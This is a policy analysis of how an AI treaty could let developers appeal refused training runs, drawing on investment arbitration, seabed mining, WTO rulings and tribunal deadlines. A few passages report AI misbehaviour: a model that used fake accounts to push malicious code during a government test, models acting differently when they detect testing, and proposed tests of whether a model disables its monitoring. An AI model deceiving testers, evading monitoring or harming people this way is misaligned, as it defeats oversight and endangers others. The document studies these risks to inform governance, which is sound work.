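Investors had filed more than 1,300 known treaty cases by the end of 2023. One resembles a dispute over AI. In 2020, Sweden's telecommunications regulator excluded the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from new 5G networks on security grounds. Huawei began an ICSID case in January 2022 under an investment treaty that Sweden and China had signed forty years earlier, long before 5G existed.

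Critics object that the cases are slow and expensive, and that tribunals reach inconsistent results. In the best-known example, the American businessman Ronald Lauder and a Dutch company he controlled brought separate cases against the Czech Republic over the same television station. In 2001, one tribunal awarded Lauder nothing. Ten days later, another found the Czech Republic liable to the company, which eventually received about $350 million.

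Critics also point out that arbitrators depend on the parties for future appointments, and that some work as lawyers in other cases that raise the same questions. Because only the investor can normally start a case, arbitrators as a group have some interest in keeping investors willing to sue. Governments may also abandon a justified regulation for fear of damages. This last objection is the most serious for AI, because a reviewer who feared an award of several billion dollars might approve a training run they considered dangerous.

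American and Chinese developers could not rely on an investment treaty between their two countries, because none exists. Negotiations began in 2008 and stalled in 2017. A company could try to sue through a subsidiary in a third country. The tobacco company Philip Morris tried something similar when it moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong before challenging Australia's plain-packaging law. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the company had reorganized when it could already foresee the dispute. Developers could therefore bring their own appeals under an AI treaty only if the treaty explicitly allowed it.

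### The draft investment court at UNCITRAL

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, has been discussing a permanent alternative to arbitrators whom the parties choose. Its *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2025), a draft statute for a working group session in January 2026, describes two tribunals, one to hear cases and one to hear appeals. The participating states would elect the members of both, so an investor would no longer choose any of the judges in its case.

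The states' conference would try to decide by consensus. If that failed, a four-fifths majority of those voting would be enough. If fifty states voted, it would take eleven to block a decision. If the WTO had used this rule, the United States would have needed many allies to empty the Appellate Body.

When the 2026 session began, the draft did not specify the minimum number of judges for each tribunal, whether the same states would have to join both tribunals, or who would pay for them. A protocol to a broader treaty, which the working group was still discussing, would create the court, and each state would decide whether to join.

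The main drawback of an elected court for an AI treaty is that companies denied approval would have to trust judges chosen only by governments. The UNCITRAL draft reduces this problem by having a committee screen candidates before the election. But if only a few states joined an AI treaty, the United States and China could dominate the voting, and both would want judges they found acceptable.

### The International Seabed Authority

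The closest working model for an international key is the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. It operates under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1994 agreement that changed the convention's mining rules. A company that wants to explore for minerals needs a member state to sponsor it, which resembles a national key, and the Authority to approve its plan of work, which resembles an international key.

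A Legal and Technical Commission of about forty experts reviews each plan first. Governments nominate the experts, and the Authority's council elects them. Under Article 165 of the convention, the experts may base their recommendation only on grounds the treaty lists. MIRI's November agreement does not limit an inspector's grounds for refusal in this way.

If the experts recommend approval, the council's 36 governments can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority in each of four groups of members. Three of these groups have four members each, so two governments in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 opposed. If the council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. This is safer than the tacit approval in MIRI's September draft, because experts examine the plan before it can be tacitly approved.

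A rival state would have a better chance of blocking a plan by influencing the experts. If they recommend rejection or make no recommendation, the council can approve the plan only by a two-thirds majority, and three members of a four-member group can block approval. An AI agency that copied this system would have to protect its technical reviewers from political pressure even more carefully than it protects its council.

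### Who can sue the Seabed Authority

A company can challenge a refusal before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The tribunal's 21 judges choose the chamber's 11 members from among themselves. The convention's member states elect the judges by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can veto a candidate.

Article 187 of the convention lets a member state sue another member state or the Authority. It also lets a sponsored company sue the Authority for refusing it a contract or over a legal question that arises while they negotiate one. Article 188 lets either party to an existing contract take a dispute about it to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about the meaning of the convention's seabed rules to the chamber.

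Article 189 forbids the chamber to replace the Authority's discretion with its own, but allows it to decide whether the Authority misused its power. A claim of misuse of power is the nearest equivalent here to a complaint that approval was denied for political reasons. The chamber's decisions can be enforced in each member state in the same way as those of that state's highest court.

These rules give the company its own right to appeal but still require a government to support its application. An AI treaty could do the same. The applicant state would sponsor the training run, and the developer could appeal a refusal without having to persuade its government to start a diplomatic dispute. If the government no longer believed the run was safe, it could withdraw its sponsorship.

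The rules on refusals have hardly been tested. By the end of 2025, the Authority had awarded about thirty contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, and its council had not rejected any plan that the experts recommended. The chamber had issued one advisory opinion, in 2011, on the duties of sponsoring states, but no company had asked it to review a refusal. This record therefore provides little evidence of how the system would handle a rivalry like the one over AI, especially since exploring for minerals gives no state a decisive advantage over another.

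### The US turn to its own permits

The United States never joined the convention. President Reagan objected to its mining rules in 1982. The 1994 agreement met most of the American objections, but the Senate has not approved either treaty. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days, the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026, the US ocean agency adopted a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

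The Metals Company already held exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. It complained that the Authority had failed for years to finish the rules for commercial mining. Nauru could have asked the chamber to rule on that failure, because Article 187 covers the Authority's omissions as well as its acts. Nauru did not, and the company turned instead to the United States, which is outside the system. The Authority's secretary-general and the Chinese government both said that the American policy violated international law.

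The episode shows that a right of appeal won't keep a company in an international system if the company can get permission more easily elsewhere. Developers could likewise move training runs to a state outside an AI treaty, unless the treaty's members controlled the chip supply well enough to prevent it. Slow rulemaking can also drive applicants away, even when nobody has refused them permission.

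### The adjudicator in the Framework Convention proposal

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes an AI treaty with its own adjudicator. A safety protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Developers could build second-level systems with a national license that met common standards. Only an international laboratory could build third-level systems, and nobody could build fourth-level systems.

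The adjudicator would settle disputes between member states and hear some cases from countries without adequate laws, for example on liability. It would send its findings to a political council and recommend remedies or penalties. The council would set the boundaries between the risk levels, decide on enforcement, and adopt new legal rules for the adjudicator to apply.

Under this proposal, a state could stop a rival's developers by persuading the treaty's scientific commission to move their systems from the second level to the third. It is unclear who could challenge that change, because the adjudicator's listed functions do not include complaints by developers or complaints against the treaty's own institutions. The seabed convention covers both kinds of complaint. Even a state that won its case would depend on a council where its rival might have a vote. Cass-Beggs and colleagues present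 the proposal as preliminary, and they don't say who would appoint the adjudicator. Omitting the two kinds of complaint matters more than leaving the appointment unspecified, because a refused developer would still face a political appeal after the judicial one.

### Whether the United States or China would accept binding review

The United States has accepted binding rulings when it expected to gain from them. It wanted automatic adoption of WTO reports in the 1990s because other governments had been blocking rulings in its favor. It also complied with some painful defeats, as when President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs in December 2003 after the Appellate Body ruled against them and the EU threatened to retaliate. Its support for binding rulings faded as it lost more cases about its own trade defenses. It had not lost an investor-state case by 2024, but the agreement that replaced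 NAFTA in 2020 still ended investor-state arbitration with Canada and restricted it with Mexico.

China's record is better in trade than in territorial disputes. It has stayed in the interim arrangement after losing an appeal there, and the UNCITRAL working group met in Chengdu in October 2024 to discuss an appeal mechanism for investment cases. As a member of the seabed convention, China must accept the jurisdiction of the disputes chamber. But when the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea under the same convention in 2013, China refused to take part. The president of the Hamburg tribunal appointed an arbitrator on China's behalf. The rule allowing this appointment let the case continue without China, but it could not make China comply with the 2016 award, which China rejected as null and void.

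Binding review between the United States and an openly hostile state has one precedent. In 1981, to end the hostage crisis in Tehran, the United States and Iran created a claims tribunal in The Hague with nine arbitrators. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses them. American companies could file large claims directly. The agreement also set aside $1 billion of frozen Iranian money for successful American claimants, so they did not have to rely on Iran to pay voluntarily. In 1984, two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but Iran replaced them and the tribunal resumed. It has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

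That tribunal dealt with money and past events, while an AI appeal body would decide whether a competitor could build something new. Both governments would probably treat that decision as a matter of national security, the area where their records are worst. A general AI court with power over their domestic policy therefore seems unachievable.

Binding review limited to refused training runs is more plausible, particularly if an international agency held the key. The appeal would then be against the agency, whose staff could carry out the ruling. Under MIRI's November agreement, by contrast, a ruling in favor of an American company would have no effect until a Chinese inspector signed.

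## How far an appeal body may question a safety judgment

The standard of review determines how far an appeal body may replace the first decision-maker's judgment with its own. An appeal panel could not protect a refused developer if it had to accept whatever the reviewers said about safety, but if it could ignore them, a few lawyers would decide which AI models are too dangerous to train. Four levels of review cover most of the range.

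| Level | What the panel asks | Pretext it would catch | Pretext it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | Did the reviewers follow the required steps and give reasons? | A hasty refusal with skipped steps | A false reason in a well-prepared file |
| Abuse of power | Did they act for a forbidden purpose, or without any rational ground? | An openly political refusal, or an absurd reason | A plausible reason with weak evidence |
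| Evidence | Does the evidence they relied on support their conclusion? | An exaggerated danger | A harsh but defensible reading of uncertain evidence |
| Full rehearing | Would the panel itself refuse the run? | Most refusals of runs that the panel considers safe | A political refusal of a run that the panel also considers dangerous |

Suppose Chinese reviewers refuse an American training run because its new method might teach the model to hide its abilities from testers. They cite an experiment in which a small model trained this way hid an ability in 2 of 400 trials. A panel that checked only procedure would uphold the refusal if the letter was complete and on time. A panel looking for abuse of power would probably uphold it too, because many experts share the worry. A panel that examined the evidence would ask how often a model trained by ordinary methods did the same thing. If that rate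 was also 2 in 400, the experiment would give no reason to blame the new method, and the panel would overturn the refusal. In a full rehearing, the panel would commission its own experiments and decide for itself whether the method was safe.

### Arbitrary decisions and misuse of power

The usual definition of an arbitrary decision comes from a 1989 judgment of the International Court of Justice. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo seized the factory of ELSI, an American-owned electronics company that was about to close it and dismiss the workers. A higher Italian official later annulled the seizure as unlawful. The United States argued that the seizure had also been arbitrary, but the court disagreed. It described arbitrariness as "a wilful disregard of due process of law", an act that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety". An act can be unlawful without meeting that description,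 and the mayor had cited a legal power and explained why he was using it.

This test would catch a reviewer who refused a training run without explanation or for a reason unrelated to AI, but a reviewer who cited a real criterion and explained the refusal in measured language would nearly always pass.

Under Article 189 of the law of the sea convention, the Seabed Disputes Chamber can review misuse of power but cannot replace the Seabed Authority's discretion or strike down its general rules. It can only decide whether applying a rule in a particular case would breach a contract or the convention. If an AI treaty copied this limit, a hostile state could discriminate through the rules themselves, for example with a safety limit that only one country's training methods exceed. The appeal panel could then protect a developer only if the treaty itself required equal treatment.

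Misuse of power is also hard to prove, because most of the evidence is in the files of the government that refused approval. Judge Lin could read the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic, but a Chinese or American agency would not willingly give its internal correspondence to an international panel. An applicant without those files could still challenge the published evidence.

### Beef hormones and New Zealand apples

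The WTO's food-safety agreement normally requires governments to base import restrictions on a scientific assessment of the risk. In 1998, WTO judges ruled that a review of such an assessment should involve neither complete deference nor a full rehearing.

That case concerned the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU lost, and the United States and Canada raised tariffs on its goods in retaliation. The EU then commissioned new studies, adopted a revised ban in 2003 and argued that the retaliation should end. A panel consulted scientists and found the new assessment inadequate. In October 2008 the WTO Appellate Body overturned that finding in *US – Continued Suspension*. It said the panel had in effect polled its scientists and sided with the majority or the best-argued opinion, and should instead have asked whether respectable science and coherent reasoning supported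 the EU's view.

Two of the scientists had also helped produce the international evaluations that the EU was disputing, and the Appellate Body found this unfair to the EU. A panel hearing an AI dispute would have the same difficulty, since the people who understand a safety test best are often the ones who designed it. The Appellate Body did not settle whether the revised ban was lawful, so the scientific dispute was still open ten years after the first ruling.

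*Australia* (2010), the WTO Appellate Body's report on a ban on New Zealand apples, explains the test in more detail. A panel should first check that the science comes from a respected and qualified source. A minority opinion is acceptable if other scientists would recognize it as legitimate science. The panel should then check whether the government's conclusions follow from that science. It can be stricter about this second step because it doesn't have to do its own research.

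Australia had kept New Zealand apples out for ninety years. New Zealand asked for access in January 1999, and Australian officials finished their risk analysis in November 2006. They recommended allowing the apples in only under strict conditions, mainly because of two plant diseases, fire blight and European canker, and an insect, the apple leafcurling midge. The officials estimated the probability of each step in a pest's path from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian one, then combined the estimates. Where data were limited, a team of six used its judgment.

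Some of the numbers exaggerated the risk. For events that would almost certainly not happen, the team spread the probability evenly between zero and one in a million, which gives an average of one in two million. If Australia imported 100 million apples a year, that average would imply 50 such events a year. If the true probability were one in a billion, there would be one event every ten years.

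Australia argued that each estimate only had to fall within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. The Appellate Body disagreed. The risk analysis gave no separate reasoning for its final conclusions, so a panel that could not examine the intermediate estimates would have had almost nothing to review. The team was free to use expert judgment, but it had to explain how it reached its numbers and could not disregard the available evidence. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia apples dispute*, the panel ruled against all sixteen conditions, and the Appellate Body upheld its key findings. *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) reports that Australia ended the ban in 2011.

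This approach would work well against a reviewer who exaggerates a danger in an AI training run. Checking the source of the science would help less, because a reviewer could find a qualified source for almost any decision. Some respected AI researchers would stop nearly all advanced training, while others see little risk of catastrophe. The panel would therefore mainly have to check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and whether the reviewers had trusted the same sources when reviewing their own country's runs.

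Australia had also argued that the panel should have asked whether the faults it found were serious enough to undermine confidence in the whole analysis. The Appellate Body set no general rule on this. An AI treaty should set one, because a long safety assessment will always contain some mistakes, and a trivial mistake should not allow a dangerous training run to go ahead.

WTO judges apply a different standard when an exporter argues that a milder restriction would be enough. In the apples case, the panel avoided making its own assessment of the milder restrictions New Zealand proposed, and the Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced". According to the Third World Network, Australia objected that a panel could now accept a government's risk assessment under one rule and replace it with the panel's own view under another. The objection would be stronger for AI, where a panel might wrongly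 decide that a cheaper safeguard was good enough. An appeal body would be safer asking only whether the reviewers had considered the alternative and had a coherent reason for rejecting it.

### Three refused permits

Investment tribunals have reviewed environmental permits, which resemble training approval because a company cannot build or operate without them. Three cases show how tribunals have found a refusal unfair without deciding the scientific question themselves.

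In 1996 the Spanish company Tecmed bought a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo in northern Mexico. The landfill needed a federal permit that had to be renewed each year. In November 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew it and ordered the landfill to close. IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018) summarizes the agency's stated reasons, which included accepting liquid and infectious waste without permission and storing waste bound for other sites. But another federal agency had investigated breaches at the landfill, imposed fines, and concluded that the breaches had no significant effect on public health or the environment. Residents had protested against the site, and local politicians wanted it gone. Tecmed had already agreed to move it farther from the city.

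In *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), an ICSID tribunal concluded that political and social pressure had driven the decision to close the landfill and that closure was disproportionate to the breaches. It found that Mexico had expropriated the landfill and treated Tecmed unfairly, and awarded about $5.5 million plus interest.

Crystallex, a Canadian company, signed a contract in 2002 to mine gold at Las Cristinas in Venezuela, and it needed an environmental permit. In May 2007 the environment ministry told Crystallex it would receive the permit once it posted a bond and paid certain taxes. Crystallex posted the bond. In April 2008 the ministry refused the permit, citing damage to a forest reserve, harm to indigenous people, and global warming. In its short letter, the ministry hardly engaged with the environmental studies Crystallex had submitted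 over several years. Senior officials later announced that the state would take over the mine, and in 2011 the state cancelled the contract.

In 2016 the tribunal found the refusal arbitrary and inconsistent with the ministry's earlier letter. It also found that Venezuela's conduct as a whole amounted to expropriation, and awarded $1.202 billion plus interest. The arbitrators accepted that they should not second-guess whether a government's environmental reasons were correct or how much weight it gave them, but they objected that the ministry had given almost no reasoning to assess.

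The American investors behind Bilcon wanted to open a quarry and shipping terminal at Whites Point in Nova Scotia, and needed environmental approval from the provincial and federal governments. A joint review panel advised against the project in 2007, mainly because it conflicted with the community's "core values", and both governments followed the advice. Two of the three arbitrators found in 2015 that Canada had treated the investors unfairly. Officials had encouraged the project, nobody had warned the investors that core values could decide the matter, and the review panel had not properly examined whether safeguards could prevent the likely environmental harm, as Canadian law required. The two arbitrators also found that Canada had treated comparable projects more favorably.

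The tribunal did not find that Canada had tried to hold back an American company. The dissenting arbitrator, Donald McRae, argued that the majority had treated a possible mistake under Canadian law as a treaty breach, and that this might discourage future review panels from listening to local communities. The investors had asked for more than $400 million, but in 2019 the tribunal awarded them $7 million because they had not shown that a fair review would have approved the quarry.

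In each case the tribunal compared the refusal with something already on record, such as another agency's findings, the ministry's own earlier letter or the text of a law. An AI appeal panel could do the same without more technical expertise than the reviewers. But this requires earlier findings and clear rules, and AI safety has few of either.

### One safety file, two honest decisions

AI developers have begun to write formal arguments that their models are safe enough, and outsiders have begun to review those arguments. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*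 (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

An honest regulator could use this file to approve the model or to refuse it, depending on who had the burden of proof. If reviewers had to show that the model was dangerous, they would have to approve it, because even its critics thought the risk was low. They could refuse it if the developer had to show that it was safe, because the argument for safety was inadequate. A treaty that left the burden of proof open would therefore let a state apply the strict rule to a rival's training runs and the lenient one to its own, and defend both decisions with credible evidence.

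The result can also depend on which evidence the panel may consider. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of new evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A panel limited to the original file might uphold a refusal that could no longer be defended in light of later evidence. It would be better to send new evidence to the reviewers first, so that the panel isn't the first to assess it.

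Reviewers may also agree about the danger but disagree about whether a model has crossed a formal limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

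Better tests may not resolve such disagreements soon. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Behavior is harder to assess than ability, because a model may act differently when it detects it is being tested. During a British government test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer. Newer models behaved better, but the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

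All these reviews concerned existing models. Reviewers of a training run would have to predict how a model that does not exist yet would behave, so honest experts would probably disagree even more.

A simple calculation shows how two careful reviewers can reach opposite decisions. Suppose a treaty forbids any run with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Before seeing the tests, one reviewer thinks the chance is 0.5% and another thinks it is 10%. Both agree that the test results are five times as likely if the run is harmless as if it is harmful, so each divides the odds of harm by five:

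- 0.005/0.995 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.0010, or a chance of about 0.1%
- 0.10/0.90 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.022, or a chance of about 2.2%

An optimistic regulator may approve a training run that a pessimistic one would refuse, without either making a mistake with the evidence. An appeal panel that tested only the reasoning would have to uphold both decisions. It could find a political motive only if the pessimistic regulator was optimistic about domestic applications.

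In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants more effort to go into producing and publishing evidence, so that outside scientists can judge it. Reviewing the evidence would then become more useful over time, although developers would resist publishing anything that helped their competitors.

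An appeal body can usefully review a safety judgment even when the science is uncertain. Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, describes the Australian assessment as full of scientific uncertainty, but WTO judges could still find that the assessors had ignored evidence and failed to explain their estimates. When there is too little scientific evidence for a proper assessment, WTO rules allow a provisional restriction, but the government must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An AI treaty could similarly let reviewers provisionally refuse a training run if they named the evidence they lacked and helped to obtain it. The duty to help would make it harder for a rival to block a run by leaving the safety question unanswered.

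### Which mistakes are worse

A deferential panel will uphold some political refusals, and a panel that examines safety more closely will sometimes overturn an honest one. Suppose an agency refuses to approve 100 training runs. Thirty refusals are political and concern harmless runs. The other 70 are honest, and one in ten of those runs would have caused serious harm. A panel that examined the evidence might overturn 15 of the political refusals and 2 of the honest ones. A full rehearing might overturn 24 political refusals and 12 honest ones.

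If every overturned refusal led to approval, and the panel's mistakes fell at random among the honest refusals, the full rehearing would allow about 18 more harmless runs and one more harmful one. The rehearing would be worthwhile only if allowing a seriously harmful run was less bad than blocking 18 harmless ones. That might be true for a translation model, but a very capable general model could do far more harm, and the lawyers on the panel would be poorly qualified to estimate how much.

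A panel that examines the evidence seems the best compromise for most refusals. A ruling against a refusal would mean only that the reviewers had not justified their decision, so the panel could overturn it without finding the run safe or approving it. This standard would still miss a rival who takes the most pessimistic defensible view of every competitor's application. The best way to restrict that rival is to settle more of the questions before anyone applies.

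### Criteria and tests agreed in advance

WTO members may choose how much risk from imported food or pests to accept. Australia's policy was to reduce the risk to a very low level, and it could lawfully have chosen zero. If an AI treaty gave states the same freedom, a state could refuse every foreign training run by declaring that it tolerated no risk. The treaty's members should therefore set a common limit on acceptable risk in published criteria, and the appeal panel should not be able to change it.

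The panel could review measurements much more strictly. If a refusal depended on the number of dangerous texts in a dataset or the amount of computation in a training run, neutral experts could repeat the measurement, and the panel could replace the reviewers' figure with the experts'. The panel could rehear such questions in full because they require little judgment. It would defer more when reviewers predicted how the finished model would behave, and ask only whether the evidence supported the prediction.

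States could replace some of those predictions with measurements by agreeing on tests in advance. For a new training method, a treaty might require the developer to train a small model and give it 3,000 tasks in which it could disable its monitoring. The method would pass only if the model never did so. A model that disabled its monitoring once in 1,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of passing. Even a model that did so once in 10,000 tasks would fail about 26% of the time, so the treaty would also have to say when a developer could try again. In the example of the two reviewers, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of harm would fall to 1% only if the results were eleven times as likely from a harmless run as from a harmful one. States could argue about whether a test was that informative while choosing it, before they knew whose application would depend on it.

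A small model may pass a test that a larger one would fail, and a model of any size may behave well because it recognizes the test. Reviewers should therefore be able to refuse a run that has passed, provided they identify specific evidence that the test missed the danger and apply the same objection to every other run that relied on that test. An honest reviewer who discovered a new way for models to deceive their testers could meet these requirements. A rival could also meet them, but it would have to object to any of its own laboratories' runs that relied on the same test.

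Members would also have to keep the tests up to date. If changing a test required consensus, a state whose companies passed the old version could block a better one. The treaty could give each test an expiry date, after which reviewers would return to case-by-case judgment. That would be less predictable for both sides, giving them a reason to agree on a replacement.

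## Deadlines, interim permission and remedies

A ruling that overturns a refusal does little for an applicant whose competitors have trained their own models in the meantime. A rival state that only wants to slow another country down can do so by refusing on weak grounds and defending the refusal for as long as the procedure allows, even if it eventually loses the appeal.

### How long cases take

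Under the official time limits, a WTO case should take 12 to 15 months from the first request for talks to the adoption of a ruling, or at most 19 months with an appeal, according to Reich (2017), *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*. The actual averages, which include cases without an appeal, were 23 months for complaints from 1995 to 1999, 28 months for those from 2007 to 2011, and 34 months for the eight complaints from 2013 that had finished by May 2017. Reich also cites a 2007 calculation that losing governments took almost ten more months on average to comply. Under WTO rules, panels should aim to finish urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, within three months, but that target covers only the panel's own work.

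The delays grew while the number of new cases fell by about half. Reich attributes the delays partly to a shortage of experienced lawyers, translators and available panelists, so an AI appeal body with enough permanent staff could avoid some of them.

Investment cases are slower still. ICSID's current rules give a tribunal 240 days after the last submission to issue its award, but they set no limit for the whole case. Tecmed's case over its Mexican landfill took almost three years, and Crystallex's case over its Venezuelan mine took just over five. Since 2022 ICSID has offered an expedited procedure that is scheduled to take about 410 days once the tribunal is in place. Both sides must agree to use it, and a government that gains from delay has no reason to agree.

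A country that wins a trade dispute receives no compensation for the years before the ruling. South Korea complained in 2015 that slow proceedings over American duties on its steel were costing its companies $10 million a month, and that long delays made it easier for governments to keep unlawful measures in place.

### The American lead and an idle cluster

The damage from a delay depends partly on how far ahead the applicant is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This matches Epoch AI's average since 2023, during which time the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

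More recent estimates are mostly lower. *How far behind are open models?* makes a slightly different comparison, putting open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated internally that they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies completely stopped them from distilling, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. A reasonable range for the gap in late 2026 is therefore three to nine months. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of large computing clusters abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation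 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that access.

Delay also costs money. Suppose a US company has rented 100,000 Nvidia B300 AI chips, which stand idle while it waits for approval. Renting one cost $7.19 an hour on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), so all 100,000 would cost about $17.3 million a day. The table shows the cost of three delays and how much of the American lead each would use up.

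| Delay | Hire cost | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $0.52 billion | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| 90 days | $1.55 billion | 99% | 42% | 33% |
| 270 days | $4.66 billion | 296% | 127% | 99% |

A WTO case of 28 months would last four times as long as a seven-month lead.

The cost figures are probably too high, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. It might not get the full rental price, since the hourly rate fell 7% in under a month as Asian data centers that had lost Chinese customers looked for American ones. But giving up the chips altogether would be risky. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*.

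The shares apply only if the delayed model would have been the best in the world and no other American company could replace it. If another company could, the refused company would suffer but the country's lead would hardly shrink. A 90-day delay for a Chinese applicant would instead widen a seven-month gap to ten months.

The example also assumes a treaty that allows much larger training runs than MIRI's drafts do. At the efficiency the drafters assume, even 100,000 of the older H100 chips would reach the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

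### Detained ships and Olympic athletes

Some international tribunals are much faster. When a country detains a foreign ship, usually for illegal fishing, the law of the sea convention may require it to release the ship promptly in return for a reasonable bond. If the country doesn't release the ship, the ship's flag state can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal must hold a hearing within 15 days of the application and give judgment within 14 days after the hearing. It decides only whether the country must release the ship and how large the bond should be, leaving the country's own courts to decide whether the crew broke the law.

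In the first such case, Guinea detained the tanker *Saiga* in October 1997. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied for the ship's release on November 13, and the tribunal ordered it three weeks later, on December 4. Guinea released the ship only at the end of February, almost three months after the order, following a dispute about the wording of the bond.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport is faster still. At each Olympics it sets up a temporary division with arbitrators on site or on call, and a panel should normally decide within 24 hours of an application. The panel can announce the result and send its reasons later.

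Deciding quickly has left some of these rulings open to later challenge or reversal. At the Paris Olympics in 2024, the American gymnast Jordan Chiles lost a bronze medal after a panel ruled that her coach had challenged her score four seconds too late. USA Gymnastics then produced a video that it said showed an earlier challenge, but the court replied that its rules did not let it reopen the case. At the Beijing Winter Olympics in 2022, a panel let the Russian skater Kamila Valieva compete while her doping case continued, and the court disqualified her almost two years later. Sports officials could correct the results and reassign the medals, but an AI agency could not reliably recall a model that someone had copied.

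An AI appeal body could adopt several of these features. If the treaty's members chose the judges before any dispute arose, nobody would lose weeks appointing a panel. The panel could also limit itself to whether the reviewers' evidence supports their refusal, and announce its decision before it finishes writing its reasons.

The 24-hour limit would not suit a technical safety file, which may include code, data samples and months of test results. Repeating an experiment on a small model may take a week of computing, however fast the judges work. A bond would not work either, because no deposit could undo the spread of a dangerous model. Technical conditions would be more useful for AI, but the law of the sea tribunal allows only financial conditions for releasing a ship. In 2002 it rejected Australia's demand that the owner of the *Volga*, a Russian fishing vessel, fit a tracking device before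 Australia released the ship.

Thirty days seems enough to decide most appeals. Two technical experts from the appeal body could receive the application on the same day as the reviewers but take no part in the review. If the company appealed, they would already know the file. They could repeat simple measurements in the first ten days, leaving twenty for disputed tests and a hearing. But two more people would see the company's secrets in every case, including the many that nobody appeals.

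### When the reviewers do not answer

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. MIRI's September draft treats 30 days of silence as approval unless the agency extends the deadline. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| After the deadline | How a rival could exploit it | How a reckless developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The run counts as approved | Stay silent about its own country's runs, so that no written decision exists | File many long applications at once and hope that reviewers cannot finish |
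| The run counts as refused | Block the run by doing nothing and give no reasons | Appeal immediately, because a refusal without reasons is easy to overturn |
| Other reviewers take over | Use up the first deadline, then hand over a disorganized file | Answer a strict team's questions slowly and hope for a more lenient team |

The United States has tried tacit approval for dangerous products. Under a 1976 law, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, and could normally start after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Congress ended this in 2016 by requiring the agency to make a finding on each chemical before production could start. This closed a safety gap, but the agency has since missed the 90-day deadline in most cases, so manufacturers now wait longer.

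The EU uses tacit denial when people ask its institutions for documents. If an institution does not answer a repeated request in time, its silence counts as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. Exporters lacked even a refusal to challenge while the EU was quietly holding up approvals of genetically modified crops.

Austria has used a version of transfer. If an authority failed to decide within six months, the applicant could ask a higher authority to decide instead. Since 2014, such complaints have gone to an administrative court.

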